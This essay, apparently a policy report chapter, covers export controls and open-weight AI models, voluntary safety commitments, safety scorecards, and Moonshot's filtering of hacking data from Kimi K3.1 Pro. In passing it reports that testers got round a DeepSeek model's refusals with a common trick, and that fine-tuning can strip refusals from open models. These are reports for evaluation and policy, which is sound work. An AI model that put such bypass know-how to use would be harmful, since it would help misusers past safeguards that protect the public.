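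### An open-weight release the next day

On 13 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable everywhere, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them, and advertised that customers could run the model anywhere. A letter from Lutnick could not have had the same effect on GLM-5.2, because Z.ai is not an American company and the weights were public within hours.

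The US government put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. The listing doesn't stop Z.ai from publishing a model or Americans from downloading it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the timing of GLM-5.2's release was no coincidence, and group it with two other announcements. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a Japanese developer advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but the models can't have been developed in response to it, because training one takes weeks or months and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within a day of the order.

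They also argue that the episode taught foreign customers not to depend on American models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so the figures are weak evidence of the order's effect. The worry is still reasonable, because a company that lost its main AI tool overnight, without explanation, has good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve.

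GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute for the models the order had restricted, because its hacking skills were at least four months behind those of the best hosted models. Restricting Mythos 5 could therefore still delay access to its strongest hacking abilities. The order made much less sense for Fable 5 if the bypass exposed only abilities that older and open-weight models already had.

### Where export controls can still act on open weights

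In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the lawyer Joe Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that many users depend on and that a government can supervise. Existing rules suggest several possible chokepoints.

Export controls apply most clearly before release, because unpublished weights do not qualify for the published exclusion. BIS could send an American company a letter like Anthropic's while the file was still private, and the company would presumably have to hold the weights back or ask for a licence. This would be the nearest thing yet to the prior restraint in Bernstein's case, and a ban "until further notice", with no stated reasons, is what the judges objected to in 1999. Such a letter would also not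 restrict developers in China.

The US government can also control hardware, but its chip controls give it much more power over training and large-scale hosting than over a buyer who runs a single copy of a model.

Expert help may be a third thing that export controls can limit. US rules can restrict the work American citizens and residents do for foreign military intelligence services, in some cases even if no controlled product is transferred. An American engineer who fine-tuned a public model for such a service could therefore need a licence, although the model itself would not. Sophisticated foreign agencies have their own engineers, so these rules are likely to matter more for smaller agencies.

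None of these would stop a private person from downloading the weights and running them at home. A *Just Security* article against blanket bans on software exports argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and would still do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States

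In the summer of 2026, the debate in Washington shifted from what Americans export to what they download. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and that some suggested restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would follow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) interprets his remark as a complaint about trade more than safety.

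Export controls are a poor tool for this purpose because they restrict what leaves the country, and these files are coming in. Adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List would cut off their American supplies, but their published models would remain available, as Z.ai's have. As of July 2026, BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008.

A 2019 executive order on foreign information technology would be a better basis for banning foreign open-weight models. The Commerce Department used it in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, though it did not punish people who kept using the program. A free download would be harder to prohibit. The order relies on an emergency-powers statute that does not let the president block imports of "informational materials", and federal courts relied partly on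 that limit in 2020 when they halted restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer or user could argue that model weights are informational materials too. Even with clear authority, officials would need to find the copies, and *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) questions whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models.

Limits on government purchasing are easier to enforce. Several US states barred DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025, and that June members of Congress from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to keep AI from China and a few other countries out of federal agencies. As with DNA suppliers, the government can set conditions on its own spending without claiming authority over the foreign company. This puts less pressure on open-weight developers, who earn nothing directly from free downloads, but a purchasing ban still reduces their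 sales of paid services, hurts their reputation and perhaps limits their influence over what others build.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American technology companies published an open letter asking the government to build a strong American open ecosystem instead of banning open models. They warned that early restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation abroad (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories had commercial motives. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run open models, whoever made them. But the argument does not depend on those motives. An August article in Just Security similarly argues that shutting down American open-weight work would not slow China, and that universities, start-ups and foreign governments would build on Chinese models instead.

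Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works for OpenAI, had made the opposite case about a week earlier, after the release of Kimi K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because free models discourage investment in better ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* answers that customers who value the best models will keep paying for them, and that if they switch, the better models were not worth the extra money. This is a fair reply if the rival did its own research, but it is less convincing if the rival trained its model on the answers of the one it undercuts, because the company that paid for the research may then never earn the money back. Neither argument settles whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

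Tech Policy Press takes that question more seriously. It agrees with the companies that banning open models, foreign or domestic, is a terrible idea, but disagrees that such models should be exempt from safety requirements. It proposes requiring every developer to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. American law could impose this on Meta fairly easily. To reach Z.ai, the law would probably have to apply to the American businesses that host Z.ai's model or build it into their products.

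A label showing a model's country of origin would be a milder measure, and would help buyers who want to avoid Chinese models or test them more carefully. The label would have to stay with a model through later changes. Rio de Janeiro's model and Singapore's national model both started as Alibaba models, so a label that named only the last developer would not show where most of the training took place.

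## What AI companies have pledged about dangerous models

Export controls give the United States little power over a foreign developer that wants to publish its weights. Governments have therefore also asked developers for promises, much as Geneva Call asks armed groups to make them. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's new safety institute, now AISI, test their models before release. Almost six months later, three of the four had reportedly not yet provided this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

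### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before a third summit in Paris in February 2025.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a company pledges to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If nothing can reduce the risk enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It must also report publicly on how it is carrying out these commitments,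 except where a report would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. It only has to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in outside checks.

The commitments have no separate rule for publishing model weights and mention weights only in connection with protecting unreleased ones from theft. But publishing a model is a way of deploying it, so the thresholds should apply. Signatories also have to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work against it. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so a developer that took this requirement seriously would test the model with its safeguards removed, though the text could also be read as allowing a developer to test only the version it publishes.

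### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the first signatories. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry, announced its own AI Safety Commitments with 17 companies.

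In AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), signatories promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", though the text does not explain which measures are appropriate. They also promise to have specialists try to make a model misbehave before each release or update, to tell the public about its limitations and risks, and to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The text does not require a company to hold back a model that crosses a baseline. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but no organisation has the job of checking them.

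Singer thinks the Chinese text may leave out red lines because they could look too restrictive when the government wants AI to help the economy. A July 2025 revision, CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), adds a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. CAICT, the state think tank that leads the work, also said it would use disclosure and testing to get companies to follow the framework. The revision still has no threshold at which a company must keep its weights private.

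### Who has signed

The main open-weight developers fall into four groups:

- Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list in February 2025, when, as MLex (2025) reported, the number of Chinese companies on it rose.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei have signed only the Chinese commitments.
- Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon have signed only the Seoul commitments. Some of them also sell hosted models, and the commitments cover both kinds.
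- Moonshot appears on neither list.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek accepted the 2025 revision. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the company as conspicuously absent, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it as a signatory.

Moonshot's absence from both pledges matters most, because its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. But the company removed cyberattack material from that model's training data, so a developer that hasn't signed may still take precautions.

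Both pledges are much weaker than the landmine deed, under which every armed group that signs accepts the same ban, admits inspectors and lets Geneva Call publicise violations. An AI company writes its own thresholds, chooses who tests its models and decides most of what the public learns. China has no obvious inspector either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the lab can legally demand a company's model before release. The lab also develops its own models, so it would be inspecting its competitors.

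Open weights make one kind of checking easier. AISI could test Chinese open-weight models without permission, whereas Geneva Call's inspectors have to reach an armed group's territory. But AISI can only test a model this way after its developer has published the weights.

### Who published a framework

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks. Z.ai and Mistral had not, although both had signed the Seoul commitments and the deadline for publishing a framework had passed 17 months earlier. Alibaba and DeepSeek had no framework either, but they had never promised one. AI Frontiers concluded in late 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

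It can be hard to establish even whether a company has published its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, but the institute's next edition listed it as unpublished. Either the first entry was wrong or the institute changed what it counted. DeepSeek and other signatories of the Chinese commitments reportedly disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out those commitments, but these were the companies' own accounts.

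The Shanghai AI Laboratory had not signed at Seoul, but in July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a detailed framework for managing severe risks, along with the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software from AISI, so foreign practice influenced it even though it had not signed, much as some armed groups gave up mines without signing the deed.

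### Who published test results with an open release

A framework affects an open release only if the developer tests the model against it before publishing the weights. Meta published its framework in February 2025 and the weights of its Llama 4 models two months later. According to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Meta did not publish an assessment of the models against the framework, and the framework did not require it to. The public therefore could not tell whether Meta had followed its own rules. Meta's April 2026 framework provides for published reports on its most advanced models.

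In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for further safety tests, a step the Centre for Future Generations thought might set a precedent. Before publishing the model, gpt-oss, in August, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reported that even this version stayed below the level at which OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards. This is the right kind of test for an open release because it measures what a capable misuser could do with the published weights. OpenAI set the threshold and ran the test itself, though outside experts commented on the method.

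DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in a scientific paper in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. The results helped people decide how to use the model, but they came too late to affect the decision to release it.

Government tests have found weak safeguards on Chinese models. CAISI reported in September 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI isn't a neutral judge, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. But AISI found in 2026 that the safeguards on recent open-weight models were barely an obstacle, which makes CAISI's result more believable. Neither finding shows that a Chinese signatory broke a specific promise, since the Chinese commitments don't say how well a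 safeguard must work.

### What the scorecards found

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counted.

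The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each area and then averages the six areas. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety framework | Own framework published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
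| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

The failing companies are American, Chinese and French. A company can publish a framework and still get a poor grade. One reviewer considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company has clear authority to act on them. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and Meta does not disclose its thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

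The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify most of it, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as poor practice. The institute's own views also affect the scores a little, since one indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Chinese industry insiders object to being judged from a Western perspective, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). The institute tried to reduce this problem by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, which it says largely accounts for the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba.

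The scores offer little evidence that signing at Seoul changes what a company does. Mistral signed but scored lowest, below Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign. The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but signing is one of the indicators. The gap also reflects the selection effect, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety teams long before they signed.

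In an earlier scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was about 50%.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company said it would pause the training or release of more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards the policy required. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic now says it will consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

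Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose the ability to study the most advanced models. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. It had hoped that its policy would encourage governments and rivals to adopt similar limits, but most had not gone far enough. In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and has committed to outside reviews of them.

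One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore the commitment. It argues more broadly that a company that relaxes its rules whenever competitors are less careful gives them a reason to do the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

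Anthropic is right that a pause by one company gains limited time. Suppose it pauses for a year because its newest model has a dangerous ability, and an open-weight developer reaches the same ability after six months. The pause then delays public access to that ability by at most six months, and Anthropic falls behind during the other six. The Centre for Future Generations describes a similar mismatch in 2025. Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a model with higher general test scores and few constraints. The comparison is rough because general tests do not measure weapons knowledge, but it shows how little one company's threshold can achieve when others ignore it.

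The critics have the better argument, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping would lose a company money. Anthropic was already competing with less cautious companies in 2023, and DNA suppliers that question their customers face the same kind of competition. Even a six-month delay could help defenders, which was Anthropic's own reason for restricting Mythos Preview. A company can still hold a model back after giving up its promise to do so, but outsiders have less reason to count on it.

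It is unclear whether Anthropic's change breaks the Seoul commitments, and nobody has the authority to decide. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, with no exception for competition. But under the commitments, each company can set its own risk thresholds and change its approach as long as it explains why, which Anthropic did.

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option of a coordinated slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All of these statements were conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify. None of the three companies offered to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. A coordinated pause would also have to include the developers of open-weight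 models, several of whom have never accepted a threshold for stopping.

### What companies gain by signing and lose by breaking their word

Signing a pledge can make it easier for a company to sell in a regulated market. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position.

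In China, signing a pledge may earn a company some goodwill from the government. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the AI Industry Alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Joining early may therefore give a company some influence over the next set of rules and keep it from looking uncooperative. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers generally treat safety as legal compliance, and that regulators mainly care about political content and information security. Developers therefore have little reason to promise more than the government asks.

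Foreign customers could give Chinese developers a stronger incentive to meet the Seoul commitments. The developers earn little from text models at home, so much of their growth comes from abroad. The request visitors heard most often was for Washington to remove companies from its restricted lists. A credible safety record might help developers sell abroad and get companies off those lists. But Chinese open-weight models have so far become popular abroad without meeting the commitments, so customers do not seem to have insisted on them. Several developers also told the visitors that the chip shortage leaves less computing power for safety tests. This may be true, but they also have an interest in saying so because it supports relaxing export controls.

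Companies may find their staff harder to ignore than their customers. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, and by several accounts the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic. Pressure from staff works only on companies whose employees care about the promise and can easily find another job.

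Outsiders have detected apparent breaches, but the consequences have been mild. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. That August, sixty British members of parliament accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its promises, and it faced only criticism. There is no sign that the British or South Korean government has penalised Z.ai or Mistral for missing the deadline.

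American states have begun to turn parts of these pledges into law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the requirement did not apply to that model. A $1 million fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the state can investigate whether a company has broken the law, and nobody has that power under the Seoul commitments.

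The California law applies fully only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations, far more than DeepSeek used for V3. An open-weight developer that trains efficiently can therefore publish a capable model that the law does not cover.

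## Moonshot's Kimi models: a Chinese developer limits an open release

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese ones. In October 2026 it removed hacking material from the training of its newest open-weight model, although no published rule required it to.

The company had announced the previous model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and at first people could use it only on Moonshot's service. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

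The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 during this interval and published results on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the last stage of an attack, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. These results gave Moonshot little reason to hold K3 back.

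### The distillation dispute

The loudest American complaint about K3 was that Moonshot had trained it on answers collected in bulk from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Fable, according to Forkast. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of gathering Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had broken US export controls by using Nvidia chips. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed that claim by late July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Trivium China noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation.

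China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that it would take "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also called distillation common in both countries. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese ones.

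The ministry's best argument was about timing. Because of the June export order, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is little time to copy a model on a large scale, though not impossible, since the last stages of training can be short and Moonshot could have been collecting answers from older Claude models for much longer. Anthropic's account records would be better evidence than the timing.

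The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. This is plausible, because Fable 5 blocked most hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would have learned little about hacking. If so, a hosted model's safeguards also slow the progress of open-weight models trained on its answers. But the gap is not evidence of copying, because a developer that did all its own research and had little material on hacking would end up with the same weakness.

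### Removing material before a model learns from it

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added, so the filtering could affect only what the model learned in the later stages.

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Filtering means removing unwanted documents from the first two stages, or unwanted tasks from the third, before the model trains on them.

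According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company expanded the later training, though nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Z.ai had met the same problem two months earlier. It said GLM-5.3's hacking skills had advanced faster than expected during later training (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

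Filtering should last longer than refusal training because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous ability, and fine-tuning only has to change how it responds to requests. If the model never learned the ability, the attacker has to find suitable material and pay for enough training to teach it. This is still possible, because others may also have the material from which the developer learned to build the model.

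The method works best on specialised knowledge that a model cannot infer from the rest of its training data, such as unusual laboratory procedures. It works less well on hacking, because an attack on a program is itself a program, and finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would also make the model worse at ordinary programming, which is what most customers pay for.

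### What Moonshot measured

Moonshot trained one version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts and compared it with the version it released. The test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's normal protections switched on. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and it succeeded if it ran code of its choice within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's results for two other models.

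| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the added training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. With them, the score rose by 47.7 points, so filtering removed about a sixth of the new hacking ability. Although filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, an attacker whose first try fails can run the model again. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, these scores would mean that the model succeeds on about 54% of attempts without the cuts and 43% with them. The attacker would then need 2.4 attempts on average instead of 1.8. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some attacks may now be beyond the model's ability, but for many others the filtering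 probably adds only a little time and cost.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but completed none of the 41 on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks are evidently easier, perhaps because of the hints. The test behind the 81% score starts from a known flaw and does not involve moving through a defended network, so the score does not mean that the model could break into 81% of real systems.

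Still, this is better evidence than most companies provide about their safeguards. Moonshot compared two versions of K3.1 Pro that differed mainly in the removed material. Comparing K3.1 Pro with another company's model could not isolate the effect of filtering, because the two would differ in many other ways. Anyone can test the version Moonshot released, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because only Moonshot has the other version.

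Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than hosted models that had been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the model also scores below DeepSeek's, which it would have beaten without the filtering. Because the limit is relative, open-weight models can become more dangerous as hosted models improve, provided they stay a few months behind. The same ability is also riskier in an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the model after its release. Moonshot's limit gives defenders some time to prepare, but it doesn't rule out any specific ability as too dangerous to publish.

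### Whether filtering survives fine-tuning

The best-known test of how long the effects of filtering last is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some of the models on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small AI model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

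The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this, performing more than ten times as well as models protected only by existing methods applied after training.

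Three hundred million tokens is a lot for a hobbyist to collect on one dangerous subject, but only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. The study therefore shows that filtering can stop a casual attacker, but it is weak evidence about a government that could pay for far more training. It also found a simpler weakness in filtering, since a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. This weakness matters more as people connect models to search engines and document collections.

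*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering had a weaker effect on smaller models.

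Neither study is strong evidence about K3.1 Pro, which is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the pre-training data, so its models never saw most of the dangerous text. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, starting from a model that could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. Both studies also removed factual knowledge, whereas Moonshot wanted to limit a skill that overlaps with programming. K3.1 Pro is already strong at programming, so fine-tuning it on security tasks may recover the missing 9.5 points fairly easily. Few attackers would need to do so, since the published model already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

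### Beijing's talks with developers, and a plan for three tiers

Chinese officials were discussing limits on their own developers before K3 appeared. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and says that the commerce ministry led them and the state planning agency took part. Companies in the talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the discussions covered models they had not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). RANE (2026), summarising a Reuters report of 7 July, says that officials considered licences for both open and closed models. They also considered making the theft or leaking of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

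One option was to stop foreign users from downloading weights while still letting them use Chinese-hosted services, according to OODA Loop. This would come close to ending open releases, because a file that anyone in China can download will soon be available everywhere.

Chinese scholars have proposed something less sweeping. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers, which Cheung and Wang describe:

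- Developers of basic, general-purpose open models would only have to file details with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier models would need a security assessment and would fall under export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would stay closed in principle, or open only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. K3.1 Pro would probably be listed under the second criterion even after Moonshot's cuts, as would every other leading open-weight model. A rule that strict would end the release of capable programming models, which may be why officials have not taken it up.

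### The October draft

On 16 October, a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws. It would also restrict the export of models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Both K3 and K3.1 Pro exceed that size.

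But the draft places few limits on open releases. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, much like the published exclusion in US law. Future open releases would qualify for an automatic licence. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, a ministry spokesperson said this would let a company export more or less as soon as it applies. That is closer to Chen's lowest tier than to the security assessment he wanted for frontier models. The draft also doesn't restrict hosted services, so foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app or website. The United States had treated that kind of access as an export in its June order against Anthropic.

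The spokesperson did not explain how the ban on malware technology would apply to a general model that can also write malware. If the ban covered such models, an automatic licence would presumably not help, and Beijing could block many of China's leading open releases. A ban on specialised tools alone would hardly affect those releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) points towards this narrower reading, because its examples of prohibited technology are models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

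The ministries set a comment period on the draft that ran until 15 November, and they had not issued a final version by 22 October. The previous revision of the list took about six months from draft to adoption, so this one was probably still a draft in early December. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), has an interim rule that took effect immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. An open licence might count as licensing for use abroad, though the notice does not mention open releases. Registration informs the government of an export but does not require the government's approval.

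### Will Beijing restrict its strongest open models?

Cheung and Wang expect China to settle on some form of tiered control. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was already explaining the idea to the public, often a sign that officials take a proposal seriously. Gradient Flow advises businesses not to assume that every future Chinese model will be released worldwide with downloadable weights, and to keep a second supplier ready.

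China also has strong reasons to keep its models open. Its government, banks and army can run an open-weight model on their own machines with classified data, and no foreign company can cut them off. Free models win users in developing countries, and one Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang expects those countries to adopt Chinese technical standards along with the models. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that open release adds little danger for China. He argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. His argument is fair for rival governments but less reassuring about criminals, who may need only a single copy.

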